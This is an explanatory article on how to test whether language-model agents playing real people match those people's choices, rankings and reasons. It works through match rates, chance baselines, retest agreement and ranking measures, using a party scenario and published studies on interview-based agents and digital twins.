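# Testing whether a language model playing a person chooses, ranks and reasons as that person does

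## What it means to test a simulated person against a real one

Social scientists and market-research companies now put survey questions and hypothetical situations to large language models as well as to people. They give the model a description of somebody, tell it to answer as that person would, and treat the reply as evidence about the person or about others like them. Names for this practice include silicon sampling, synthetic respondents and AI surrogates. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines it by its aim of producing accurate and verifiable data that researchers can use as if it came from human subjects. Researchers can tell whether a given simulation achieves this only by comparing its answers with real ones.

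### Building an agent

In the simplest set-up, the researcher writes a description of a person, called a *persona*, and gives it to the model. The model then receives a scenario (anything from one survey question to a paragraph of story), the options, and finally an instruction to answer as the person described, often with only a number or a letter. A language model answering under such an instruction is called an *agent*.

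Personas vary widely in length. A whole persona can be one sentence, such as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man," which Anthis and colleagues give as a typical example. Some researchers write personas by hand, some generate them with a model, and some take them from real data, according to *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025), a review of simulations in which many agents interact. *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) used much longer personas. An AI voice interviewer talked with 1,052 American adults for about two hours each, producing transcripts that averaged 6,491 words. The researchers then made five agents for each participant, one each from demographic facts, a paragraph the participant had written, survey answers, the interview, and the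 interview combined with the survey answers. Their earlier analysis used OpenAI's GPT-4o; the current one, which supplies the figures below, uses Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5.

An agent built from extensive data about one real, identified participant is a *digital twin*. Wang, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?*, test twins from Twin-2K-500, a dataset of 2,058 Americans who each answered more than 500 questions over four survey waves. A researcher can also give an agent only a short demographic persona copied from a real participant and compare their answers. But thousands of other people fit the same few facts and disagree with one another, so even an agent that interpreted the persona perfectly would answer differently from many of them.

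### What people want agents for

The appeal of simulating people is speed and cost. A city that changes its fares, or a ministry that redesigns a benefit, has to estimate in advance how people will react, and a survey seldom covers the exact group and the exact change, as Imam (2026) observes in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*. Imam founded a company that develops a commercial simulation platform for such decisions, and a trial of the platform shows how much the result can depend on the set-up. The trial simulated 1,425 riders whose journeys would be longer during a planned metro closure. When the model had no starting estimate, 45% of the riders changed their behaviour, compared with 11.8% when it started from a conventional transport-planning estimate. Imam prefers the second figure because without the estimate the model's answers barely varied with the length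 of the delay. That is a reasonable ground, but neither figure can be checked yet because the closure has not happened.

Researchers can also use agents for smaller jobs, such as finding questions in a draft questionnaire that respondents will misread, or trying out several designs or messages and taking only the most promising to human participants. Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models can predict the results of social science experiments*, surveyed 460 social scientists about probable uses and then tried several of those uses, including pilot testing and choosing between interventions. Cummins (2025), in *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, names Toluna, Ipsos and Qualtrics among the firms that market synthetic participants or panels, either to supplement human respondents or to replace them.

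Replacing human participants with simulations requires much more evidence than supplementing them. In *This human study did not involve human subjects*, Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026) describe two approaches. Some researchers simulate first and then check the interesting results on people, while others check a model on one set of questions and then trust it on others. A bad simulation wastes a follow-up study in the first approach, but its errors become the findings in the second. Hullman and colleagues conclude that partial evidence of resemblance cannot rule out systematic bias, and so cannot support a confirmatory study on its own. Anthis and colleagues are far more hopeful about the method, but they also recommend it for now only for pilot and exploratory work.

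Some critics doubt the premise. Recht (2026), in *Frontiers in Making up People*, distinguishes polls that measure something that exists from polls that forecast something that has not happened. An election forecaster may use any model, because the ballot count will show whether the forecast was right. There is no such count for an agent's opinion on gun control, so the only way to check it is to ask people.

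### From believable behaviour to real answers

Early work on these agents did not ask people about themselves. In *Generative Agents*, Park, Morris and colleagues (2023) filled a small game town with 25 invented characters. Each began as a paragraph of description, and the software then recorded what the character saw and did, drew conclusions from that record and made plans. The researchers interviewed the characters with questions such as what they would do if their breakfast were burning. Each of 100 evaluators watched a replay of a character's life and then ranked answers by how believable they were. The ranking included answers from paid workers who had watched the same replay and written in the character's voice. On the researchers' rating scale, the full system scored 29.89, the paid workers 22.95, and a version of the system with no memory, reflection or planning came last at 21.21.

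Believability may be enough for a game or for rehearsing a difficult conversation, but it cannot show that an agent predicts a living person. The characters in the town had no real counterparts, so there was no fact about what any of them would have done. Evaluators can also prefer a machine's answer to a person's, as the human writers' poor results showed, so their preference is a weak guide to what people do.

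Larooij and Törnberg credit the 2023 game-town study with setting off the rapid growth of simulations with interacting agents, and they find that later studies still often rely on whether the output looks right. An earlier version of their review, *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (2025), takes a different standard from older writing on simulation, under which a model is valid if its output is accurate enough for its intended purpose across the situations where its makers plan to use it. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) applies much the same standard to twins, testing whether their answers support the same inferences as human data rather than whether they seem human on the surface. The project that used the 1,052 interviews also follows this approach. Joon Sung Park, the first author of the game-town study, led that project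 too, but this time each agent was based on a real person whose answers could show that the agent was wrong.

### Three things an agent can get right

"Accurate enough for the purpose" leaves open what the agent should be accurate about, and studies of simulated people aim at three different targets.

The narrowest comparison is between one person and the agent playing that person. If Maria answered "agree", researchers check whether her agent did too. They commonly report the match rate, which is the share of such decisions on which the person and the agent make the same choice.

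A city planning a fare rise cares less about Maria than about how many riders object, which makes the group's distribution of answers the target. One way to score it is the total variation distance, which Imam uses:

$$\mathrm{TVD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{k}\left|p_k - \hat{p}_k\right|$$

$p_k$ is the share of real people who chose option $k$, and $\hat{p}_k$ is the simulated share. If 60% of real riders object and 70% of simulated riders do, the distance is 0.10, which means one in ten simulated answers would have to change for the two distributions to match. A model can predict these shares without simulating any individual. Imam's model takes a country's overall answers to a question and predicts how the answers of a group, such as women over 65, differ from them.

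A simulation can have the right average and still get the distribution wrong. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, describe agents that behave like an "average persona", clustering on typical answers and losing the variety of a real population. They reviewed 21 recent simulation studies and found that fewer than half explicitly assessed variance. Most of those that did assess it reported less variety among agents than among people. Work at the Pew Research Center points to distortion between groups as well. Synthetic respondents exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal, according to Smith (2026), in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*. Surveys of digital twins estimated public opinion poorly and made especially large errors for Republicans and Black adults, Smith (2026)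 reports in *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?*

The remaining target is an experimental effect. An experimenter shows one version of a text to half the participants and another version to the rest, and the effect is the difference between the two average answers. To simulate this, a researcher shows both versions to agents and calculates the same difference. Ashokkumar and colleagues did so for 469 effects from 70 survey experiments with 119,330 participants. The predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones but were systematically too large. This error matters little for choosing between two messages, since the better one still comes out ahead, but it is a serious problem for working out how many participants a study needs, because an inflated effect makes a small study look sufficient.

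Success on one target does not carry over to another, and a thought experiment from Wang and colleagues shows why. Take a set of agents that reproduces both the distribution and the effect, and reassign their answers at random among the people in each condition. Every group total stays as it was, yet no answer now has anything to do with the person it is supposed to represent. To detect this, Wang and colleagues subtract the average of the relevant condition from each answer, for people and twins separately, and correlate what is left:

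$$\rho_T = \mathrm{Corr}\left(Y - E[Y \mid T],\; \hat{Y} - E[\hat{Y} \mid T]\right)$$

$Y$ is the person's answer, $\hat{Y}$ the twin's and $T$ the condition. A correlation $\rho_T$ near zero means that the twins' answers don't predict who answers higher or lower than others in the same condition. In a framing task, which measures how changing a description alters people's answers, the effect was 0.761 standard deviations in people and 0.941 in their twins. That is a decent simulation by the standard of the third target, but $\rho_T$ was 0.003. The reverse happened in a task called Proportion Dominance, where $\rho_T$ was 0.260, the highest of the twelve tasks, but the twins' average effect had the wrong sign (−0.040, against 0.224 in people).

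The interview study reports all three in one sample, and the results for its richest persona are uneven in this way. Agents given the interview and survey answers matched participants on 72.8% of questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes. The standard deviation of their answers was 87% of that of the real answers. Across five experiments, the median effect was 4.9 times too large. No single figure therefore shows how good the simulation is, and a company that advertises one has chosen a target, even if it doesn't say so.

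### A sound basic test

Whatever the target of the comparison, people and agents should read the same words. *Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) compares how people and models rate short descriptions of cases, keeping the wording and language otherwise identical. It made only two changes for the models, leaving out how many cases there would be and asking for just a number in reply. Matching the wording is not enough, however, because simulated answers vary systematically between phrasings that mean the same thing, as *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test* (2026) stresses. An apparent difference between two advertising messages may therefore come from how the prompts were phrased, so anyone comparing messages should repeat the comparison under several equivalent phrasings.

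The persona must not contain the answers, because finding a stated answer in a long transcript, though useful, is a different ability from predicting an answer the person never gave. Park, Zou and colleagues removed each target question from the survey answers they gave the agent, and when testing a personality trait, they removed every item on that trait. They also screened all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions for near-duplicates and dropped 27 survey questions. Even so, by their count the interviews still contain the answer to about one in ten scored questions, because people mention things unprompted.

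Option order needs the same care. When *Beyond Marginal Distributions* (2026) flipped the answer scale, the mean answer moved by about 0.20 on a scale from 0 to 1, towards the options listed later. The model was small, which may partly explain the size of the shift. The paper's remedy was to flip the scale for half the samples, which takes little extra work. Options with no natural order can be shuffled at random instead.

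Each agent should be run several times, because a language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, and only repeated runs can show whether its answers change more or less often than a person's. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) counts how often two answers to one question fall on opposite sides of the scale's midpoint. Real people surveyed ten days apart switched sides in 8.1% of cases. Agents built by existing methods on one model, Qwen, switched in 14.9% to 18.1%, so a simulated panel would have shown changes of opinion that had not happened. On another model, Gemma, nearly every kind of agent switched less often than people do.

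People are inconsistent too, so they need to answer the same questions twice. Participants in the interview study repeated their answers to the General Social Survey 79.5% of the time when asked again two weeks later. The agents' score of 72.8% is 27 points below perfect agreement but only about 7 points below this *retest agreement*.

Finally, the researcher should fix the set-up before looking at the human answers, because trying many set-ups and reporting only the best overstates how well the model matches people. Cummins simulated 85 people's responses to two psychological scales in 252 defensible ways, varying the model, its randomness or reasoning settings, the amount of demographic detail and the number of questions per prompt. Set-ups that did well at one of three tasks (ranking the participants, matching the distribution of scores, and recovering the correlation between the two scales)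 often did poorly at another. In a reanalysis of a published study, the correlation between human and simulated patterns ranged from 0.23 to 0.84 across 66 set-ups.

### Ten people at a party

An invented case helps show what different tests would count as success. At a party, a man keeps pressuring a woman who is smiling. A bystander can (A) tell him to stop, (B) join the conversation, (C) ask the host for help, or (D) leave it alone. Ten people read the scenario and choose, and so does an agent simulating each of them.

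| | P1 | P2 | P3 | P4 | P5 | P6 | P7 | P8 | P9 | P10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | B | B | B | B | B | C | C | C | A | D |
| Agent | B | B | B | B | C | B | B | C | B | B |

When the researcher puts the scenario to the ten people again later, eight of them repeat their choice.

There are four competing views of what would make these agents good simulations. The most common is that each agent should pick the option its person picked. Others hold that it should rank all four options as the person would, since two people who both choose B may differ sharply over whether D is tolerable. A more demanding view is that the agent should also give the person's reasons. If someone joins the conversation because the woman's smile looks forced, an agent that joins because the party looks fun has failed to simulate them. Finally, some would have the ten people judge their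 own agents by reading what the agents said and pointing out what is wrong with it.

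## The view that the agent should pick what the person picks

Most people who pay for a simulation want to know what somebody will choose, such as whether a rider will accept a higher fare, which answer a voter will tick, or whether a worker will save for retirement. According to the first view, the agent playing Maria is a good simulation if it chooses what Maria chooses, regardless of how it reaches that choice.

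Choices make good evidence because they leave little to dispute. A researcher can record Maria's choices before running the agent, then count how many the agent matches. Nobody has to judge whether two explanations mean the same thing or whether an answer sounds like her, so two laboratories with the same data will get the same score, and a company selling agents can't defend a wrong answer as plausible. Researchers can also pay participants according to what they choose, which gives people less reason to choose something just to look good.

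Critics may find this view shallow, and the other three views all hold that something besides the choice matters. Defenders can fairly reply that if Maria's priorities and reasons affect what she does, an agent that gets them wrong will eventually choose wrongly too, and a long enough series of choices will reveal it. This depends on which choices are in the series, because an agent with the wrong priorities can still pass a test of questions on which nearly everybody agrees.

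On this view, an agent should also make the mistakes the person makes. Garzón, Baron and colleagues (2026), in *From Demographics to Survey Anchors*, built agents of French, German and Spanish people aged 50 and over from a European survey on ageing and retirement. Some agents received seven demographic facts, and others received about 175 of the person's survey answers. On questions of financial knowledge and arithmetic, the demographic agents gave too many correct answers and too few "don't knows". The agents with survey answers made the same error to a smaller degree. The extra correct answers are a fault in the agents, because anyone planning pension advice needs to know what people get wrong.

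### Counting matches

The match rate over $N$ decisions is

$$M = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\hat{y}_i = y_i\right]$$

where $y_i$ is the person's choice, $\hat{y}_i$ is the agent's, and the bracket equals 1 when they agree and 0 when they don't. At the party, the agents match P1 to P4 and P8, so $M$ is 50%.

That sounds respectable for four options, since random guessing would average 25%. But five of the ten people chose B, so a researcher who wrote down "B" ten times would also score 50%, without a language model or a single persona. This is the common-answer baseline:

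$$M_0 = \max_k p_k$$

Here $p_k$ is the share of people who chose option $k$. With many questions, the researcher averages the share who gave the most common answer to each. If an agent scores no higher than $M_0$, this measure gives no evidence that it captures anything about the individual.

Cohen's kappa builds a correction of this sort into the score. It compares the observed match rate with the rate that would arise by chance if the researcher dealt out the agents' answers at random among the people:

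$$\kappa = \frac{M - p_e}{1 - p_e}, \qquad p_e = \sum_k p_k\,\hat{p}_k$$

The agents chose B eight times and C twice, so $p_e = 0.5 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 0.46$, and $\kappa = 0.04/0.54$, or about 0.07. A $\kappa$ of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

Macro-F1, a measure from machine learning, gives every option equal weight however rarely people choose it. For each option, the researcher divides twice the number of matches on that option by the number of people plus the number of agents who chose it, and then averages over the $K$ options:

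$$\text{macro-F1} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k}\frac{2\,m_k}{n_k + \hat{n}_k}$$

At the party, the F1 scores are 0.62 for B, 0.40 for C and zero for A and D, so macro-F1 is 0.25. Macro-F1 is useful when the rare answers are the important ones, but in a small sample a single answer can change it a lot. If P9's agent had chosen A, that one extra match would have raised the match rate from 50% to 60% and macro-F1 from 0.25 to 0.52.

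To allow for people's own inconsistency, some researchers divide the match rate by retest agreement, $R$:

$$\text{normalised accuracy} = \frac{M}{R}$$

At the party $R$ is 80%, so the agents' normalised accuracy is $0.5/0.8 = 0.625$. The table compares the agents with the researcher who always writes "B".

| Measure | Ten agents | Always "B" |
|---|---|---|
| Match rate | 50% | 50% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.07 | 0 |
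| Macro-F1 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Normalised accuracy | 0.625 | 0.625 |

The agents do slightly better on kappa and macro-F1, but ten people are too few to take that seriously. The 95% Wilson interval for five matches out of ten is about 24% to 76%, so the agents could be no better than random guessing, or they could be rather good. With a hundred people and the same match rate, the interval would still be 40% to 60%.

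### Merging options raises the score

A researcher can raise any match rate by merging options. If the only question about the party is whether the bystander did anything, A, B and C become one answer, and the agents' match rate rises from 50% to 90%, even though the agents have no more information about the guests than before. The common-answer baseline also rises to 90%, because nine of the ten people did something.

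The same thing can happen in published results. Choi, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?*, assembled 307 moral dilemmas, about half based on film plots and half on decisions an AI system might face. Each began with two options, and the researchers added a compromise and a "reframed" option that changed the terms of the conflict. Five people and 15 language models judged each dilemma, and the people's majority vote decided the human answer. The models played no persona, so the study compares them with a small group's verdict, not any one person's.

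Agreement on the exact choice among four options was modest, with macro-F1 averaging 0.349 on the film dilemmas and 0.389 on the AI ones. Choi and colleagues also scored the options in two pairs, the original two and the added two. When people chose an original option, the models also chose an original option about 50% of the time. When people chose an added option, the models did too 69% of the time on the film dilemmas and 65% on the AI ones. The researchers conclude that models agree with people much more strongly on the added options.

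That conclusion calls for caution, because a model choosing at random would score 50% on either pair. A model that tends to pick the added options regardless of the person will also score well where people chose them and badly elsewhere. On the AI dilemmas, GPT-5 picked an added option in 66% of the cases where people had and 65% of the cases where they hadn't, so its choices gave almost no information about theirs. The published scores imply that people preferred an added option in 100 of these 151 dilemmas. Always choosing an added option would therefore be right 66% of the time, while the average model was right about 60% of the time. On the film dilemmas, the models did slightly better than this baseline, at about 60% against 56%.

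The wording of the options matters too. People chose the added options about equally often whether a human or GPT-5 had written them (60% and 62%). The 15 models chose the human-written options 41% of the time and the GPT-5-written ones 82% of the time. The two sets of options belonged to different dilemmas, so authorship may not explain the whole difference. Still, anyone testing agents would be wise to avoid options drafted by a language model.

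A match also applies only to the options offered. When people could choose a compromise or a reframed option, their majority choice was one of these in about 61% of the dilemmas. An agent that matched them on the original two options would have shown which one they disliked less, but that may not be what its user wanted to know.

### A thousand people and their agents

Park, Zou and colleagues applied this view most thoroughly, in a study with 1,052 two-hour interviews that first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*. After the interview, participants answered 177 multiple-choice questions from the General Social Survey and a 44-item personality questionnaire, played five economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview. Three of the authors have since co-founded Simile, a company that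 develops simulations of human behaviour, and two others have financial interests in such companies. The team collected the data and did the first analysis before the companies existed, but made the revisions afterwards.

The main scores are for the 150 survey questions that the interview had not also asked. The last column of the table shows how much of the distance between the common answer and people's own consistency each method covers:

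$$G = \frac{M - M_0}{R - M_0}$$

| Method | Match rate | Divided by retest agreement | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35.2% | 0.44 | – |
| Most common answer | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Agent: self-written paragraph | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Agent: demographic facts | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Agent: survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 49% |
| Agent: interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
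| Decision trees | 72.6% | 0.91 | 66% |
| Agent: interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| Fine-tuned model: interview and survey answers | 75.2% | 0.95 | 79% |
| Participants, two weeks later | 79.5% | 1 | 100% |

An agent that knows a person's age, sex, race, party and ideology does only about one percentage point better than always choosing the most common answer to each question. The interview and the survey answers help much more. Because the baseline takes the most common answers from the sample itself, which could give it an unfair advantage, Park and colleagues also tried the most common answers from the public 2022 round of the same survey, on the 132 questions where this was possible. These answers matched 56.3% of participants' answers, against 57.2% for the sample's own most common answers. On those 132 questions, the demographic, interview and combined agents close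 6%, 51% and 68% of the gap, so the result does not depend on the exact set of questions.

The decision trees are a conventional machine-learning method. For each question, the researchers trained a set of trees on about 840 other participants' answers to it, then used the trees to predict a person's answer from their remaining survey answers and demographic facts. The trees do as well as the best ordinary agent. Even with only 200 people's answers to learn from, they reach 69.8%, slightly more than the interview agent. The agent doesn't need anyone's answer to the question it is predicting, but this is an advantage almost only for new questions. The fine-tuned model, an open-weight model called Qwen3.5-27B with extra training on participants' answers, scores highest but depends on the same kind of data as the trees.

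The agents also don't need the full two-hour interview. When the researchers deleted a random 80% of each interview, the match rate fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. Replacing the transcript with a bullet-point summary lowered the match rate by less than one point, so most of the benefit comes from what people said rather than their phrasing.

Match rates are hard to compare across topics because some questions are easier to guess than others. The demographic agents matched 65% of answers about facts and behaviour but only 45% of answers in which people described themselves, such as their health or social class. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was similarly poor for both, at 0.08 and 0.10. The interview agents reached kappas of 0.46 and 0.45 on these topics, and 0.28 on political attitudes. This is consistent with the content of the interviews, since a model labelling the transcripts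 found the answer stated or implied for 70% of the questions about facts and behaviour but only 26% of those about politics.

### Personality and money

The personality questionnaire gives each person a score from 1 to 5 on five traits, so Park and colleagues measured how far the agents' scores were from the real ones. Demographic agents had a mean error of 0.65, the same as predicting the sample average for everyone. The error was 0.57 for interview agents and 0.47 for agents with both sources, while participants' own scores differed by 0.30 between sittings. On individual items, the best agents matched the person's exact answer only 47% of the time. This is lower than their 72.8% on the social survey, but people repeated their own answers to these items only 57% of the time.

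The games should be the best case for judging agents by choices, because participants' decisions affected their pay. In the dictator game, a participant divides five dollars with a stranger. In the trust game, one player can send money that triples on the way, and the other decides how much to return. In the public goods game, four players contribute to a shared pot, and in the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate. With choices scaled from 0 to 1, guessing at random produced a mean error of 0.39 and predicting the average produced 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 between sittings. The five kinds of agent scored between 0.27 and 0.29, with no significant difference among them, so two hours of conversation about a participant's life did not help the model predict that person's choices in the games.

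The prisoner's dilemma also shows how a match rate can favour the less informative agent. Of the participants, 64% cooperated. The demographic agents cooperated 98% of the time and matched 63% of participants, while the interview agents cooperated 75% of the time and matched only 60%. Kappa, calculated from these rates, favours the interview agents, at about 0.07 compared with about zero for the demographic agents. When most people make the same choice, an agent that predicts some exceptions will lose matches unless it identifies them accurately, so tuning agents for match rate alone will train them to give the majority choice.

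### Where the 85% came from

In the 2024 version, Park and colleagues reported that their agents, which used GPT-4o, replicated survey answers "85% as accurately as participants replicate their own answers two weeks later". Across all 177 questions, the agents' raw match rate was 68.85% and participants' retest agreement was 81.25%, a ratio of 0.85. In *Simulating Human Behavior with AI Agents* (Stanford HAI, 2025), a brief for policymakers, the same researchers listed the 85% among their key takeaways. They suggested that accurate agents could help test reactions to public health messages, product launches and political shocks, but wrote that current designs were still some way from being reliable to use.

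The score of 0.85 is correct, but it is easy to misread as 85% of answers right. Its zero point is also misleading, because always giving the most common answer scores about 0.75 on the later set of questions. In the 2024 paper, the demographic agents already scored 0.71, so the interview accounted for 0.14 of the 0.85.

The same agents look less impressive when measured by how much of the gap between the common answer and retest agreement they closed. On the 150 questions without overlap, the GPT-4o interview agents matched 65.6% of answers, or 0.83 after normalisation, but closed about 31% of the gap. The GPT-4o demographic agents matched 56.2%, which was worse than the common answer. The newer model made a large difference, but the improvement looks small in normalised accuracy, which rose only from 0.83 to 0.88 for the interview agents.

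Averaging each person's normalised score, as Park and colleagues did, causes a further problem, because someone whose two sets of answers barely agree has a tiny denominator and can pull the average up. On the personality test, the best agents' correlation with participants was 0.86 and participants' correlation with themselves was 0.95, which gives a normalised value of about 0.91. The average of the individual ratios is 1.00, as if the agents matched participants' answers as well as participants matched their own. The latest version of the paper reports raw scores first, with retest agreement beside them, which is the better practice.

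### Why retest agreement is not a ceiling

Normalised accuracy and the share of the gap closed both treat people's own consistency as the best score anyone could reach. It usually isn't. Take somebody who gives their usual answer to a yes/no question 90% of the time and the opposite answer 10% of the time, independently on each occasion. Their two answers agree when both are usual or both are unusual:

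$$0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$$

An agent that always gives the usual answer will match them 90% of the time. Its normalised accuracy is $0.90/0.82$, or about 1.10, so it appears to know the person better than they know themselves. In fact it has an easier task, because the person's lapses count against them on both occasions and against the agent only once. The same holds for any number of options. If the person picks option $k$ with probability $q_k$, then

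$$\sum_k q_k^2 \;\le\; \max_k q_k$$

because no $q_k$ is larger than the largest one. The left side is retest agreement and the right side is the best possible match rate.

How much this matters depends on how inconsistency is spread across people and questions. On the survey's yes/no questions, participants repeated 88.4% of their answers. If every person were equally unreliable on every question, a perfect predictor could match about 94% of the answers. If instead most answers were completely firm and the rest were coin tosses, it could match only 88.4%, so retest agreement would be the ceiling. The real ceiling is presumably somewhere between the two. To illustrate, if the ceiling for the whole survey were 85%, the best ordinary agents would have closed 53% of the gap rather than 67%.

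However, participants may remember what they ticked two weeks earlier, which makes them look more consistent than they are. With only two sittings, nobody can distinguish a firm opinion from a remembered answer. Park and colleagues compared their retest results with other researchers' reliability estimates, which came from survey waves two years apart, and found their own participants more consistent on 108 of 131 questions. They conclude that two-week agreement is, if anything, a demanding standard for the agents. Memory may well have raised the participants' agreement, but the comparison cannot show that it did so enough to make up for the agent's easier task.

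Some results exceed the supposed ceiling. In the GPT-4o analysis, the interview agents matched 83% of answers to a question about having a supervisor at work. That gives a normalised score of 1.05, which means participants had repeated only about 79% of their own answers. A model that has read a two-hour interview covering someone's working life can evidently be more consistent on such a question than the person filling in a long questionnaire.

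The scores also depend on which sitting the agents are tested against. The agents with survey answers had seen what people said in the first sitting, and the main scores measure how well agents predict other answers from that sitting. Against the second sitting, the combined agents fell from 72.8% to 70.7% and the interview agents from 69.4% to 68.5%. Part of the advantage of survey answers therefore seems to come from people's mood or habits on that particular day. The lower figures are a better guide to what people will choose next month. Accuracy may be lower still on unfamiliar tasks, where studies of digital twins have found much weaker prediction of individuals.

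Even with a perfect ceiling, exact matching would be a crude standard because it treats every miss alike. P9 told the man to stop and the agent joined the conversation, but the agent would have scored the same zero if it had left the situation alone. Of the 150 survey questions, 80 have ordered answers, such as too little, about right and too much. The best ordinary agents matched 63% of answers on these questions, compared with 84% on yes/no questions. Some of the misses on the ordered questions were one step from the person's answer and others were at the opposite end of the scale, but the match rate counts them the same.

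## The view that the agent should order the options correctly

A company with a dozen ideas for a new toothpaste may only need to know which ones to drop before it pays for a human panel, not how many people would buy each one. A campaign choosing between messages is in the same position, and so is a developer deciding which version of an AI assistant to release. For these users, a good agent ranks the options as people would, even if every score it gives is too high or too low.

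An order also gives more information than a single pick. Four options can be ordered in 24 ways, and knowing someone's first choice still leaves six possible orders. Two guests might both choose to join the conversation at the party, but if they couldn't, one would fetch the host and the other would leave it alone. Matching their first choices doesn't show whether an agent has captured this difference.

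The drawback of asking for a full order is that most people can easily name a favourite but may hardly care how they rank the options they would never take. So an agent that gets the bottom of the list wrong may not have missed any preference the person would stand by.

### Comparing two orders

The simplest measure is the *top-1 match*, which is the match rate applied to first places only. *Pairwise agreement* uses the whole order. The researcher takes every possible pair of options and counts the pairs that the person and the agent put the same way round. *Kendall's tau* also subtracts the pairs they put opposite ways round. With $n$ options, of which $C$ pairs agree and $D$ pairs disagree,

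$$\text{pairwise agreement} = \frac{C}{n(n-1)/2}, \qquad \tau = \frac{C - D}{n(n-1)/2}$$

A tau of 1 means identical orders, −1 means exactly reversed ones, and random orders average 0. *Spearman's rho* looks at how far each option has moved. If $d_i$ is the difference between the two ranks of option $i$, then

$$r_s = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Because the differences are squared, one option far out of place lowers rho more than several options that are each one place out.

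Two of the party guests show how these measures can disagree with the match rate.

| | Person's order | Agent's order | Top-1 match | Pairwise agreement | Kendall's tau | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P1 | B, C, D, A | B, A, D, C | Yes | 3 of 6 | 0 | 0.20 |
| P5 | B, C, D, A | C, B, A, D | No | 4 of 6 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

P1 and P1's agent both rank joining the conversation (B) first, but the agent reverses the order of the other options. P5's agent keeps P5's top two options above the bottom two but reverses the order within each pair. If joining the conversation became impossible, P1 would ask the host for help, while P1's agent would tell the man to stop. P5 and P5's agent would both ask the host. So P1's agent better predicts what its person does at this party, where P5's agent gets the first choice wrong, but P5's agent is more reliable if the options change.

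Neither tau means much by itself. A random order of four options has a 9 in 24 chance of scoring 0.33 or higher. P1 and P5 also gave the same order, so a researcher who wrote down "B, C, D, A" for both would score a perfect 1 without using an agent. Rankings therefore need a common-order baseline, just as picks need a common-answer baseline.

Ties complicate all of these measures, and they are frequent when people rate options instead of ranking them. The simple version of tau counts a tied pair as neither agreement nor disagreement but keeps it in the denominator, so two identical sets of ratings that contain a tie score less than 1. A variant called tau-b corrects this:

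$$\tau_b = \frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(P - T_h)(P - T_a)}}$$

$P$ is the total number of pairs, $T_h$ the number tied in the human order and $T_a$ the number tied in the agent's. For Spearman's rho, the researcher gives tied options the average of the places they occupy, then calculates an ordinary correlation between the two sets of ranks. For pairwise agreement, one reasonable rule is to leave out pairs that the person tied and give half a point when only the agent tied them. Researchers also need a rule for ties in first place, because without one an agent that gives every option the same score could count as matching everybody's favourite.

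The same measures work for groups. Five of the ten guests chose B, three chose C, and A and D got one each. Eight agents chose B, two chose C and none chose A or D. Both sides therefore order the options B, C, then A and D tied, which gives a simple tau of 0.83 and a tau-b of 1. But the total variation distance between the shares is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left(|0.1-0| + |0.5-0.8| + |0.3-0.2| + |0.1-0|\right) = 0.30$$

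Three of the ten agents would have to change their answers to reproduce the real shares. A host can rely on these agents to find the most common reaction, but would wrongly conclude from them that nobody would ignore the situation.

### Four assistants, ranked by people and by agents

In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared group and individual orders in the same experiment. They brought back 530 people from 52 countries who had rated AI assistants two years earlier. Each person talked to four assistants side by side without knowing which was which. One was a standard Llama model, and another was a Llama model with information about the user added to its instructions. The other two had extra training on the earlier ratings, one on everyone's ratings pooled and the other in a way that adapted it to each individual. Participants completed four rounds, each on a different kind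 of topic, and ranked the assistants after each one.

GPT-4o acted as the agent for each participant. Its persona contained the person's demographic facts and, in the person's own words, a description of their values and a statement of how they wanted AI to behave. In one condition, the agent read the person's four conversations with the assistants and then ranked the assistants. In the other, the agent received the same topic instructions as the person, held its own conversations with the assistants and then ranked them. After rounds with technical errors were excluded, 1,855 rankings from 497 people remained for comparison.

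To get a group order, Kirk and colleagues fitted a Plackett–Luce model to each set of rankings. It gives every assistant a positive number, its worth $w$, and treats a ranking as a series of choices from whatever is left:

$$P(a \succ b \succ c \succ d) = \frac{w_a}{w_a+w_b+w_c+w_d}\cdot\frac{w_b}{w_b+w_c+w_d}\cdot\frac{w_c}{w_c+w_d}$$

The worths calculated from agents' rankings correlated with those from people's rankings at 0.99 when the agents read the human conversations and at 0.98 when they had their own conversations. The agents agreed far less closely with individual people.

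| Compared with the person's ranking | Mean Kendall's tau | Top-1 match |
|---|---|---|
| Random order | 0 | 25% |
| Agent that held its own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Agent that read the person's conversations | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The person's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |

A tau of 0.22 means the agent ordered about 61% of pairs correctly, and a tau of 0.11 means about 56%. For the last row, Kirk and colleagues converted ratings that participants gave in the same round, on a scale of 0 to 100, into an order. The row therefore shows how consistent people are between two ways of asking, not their retest agreement.

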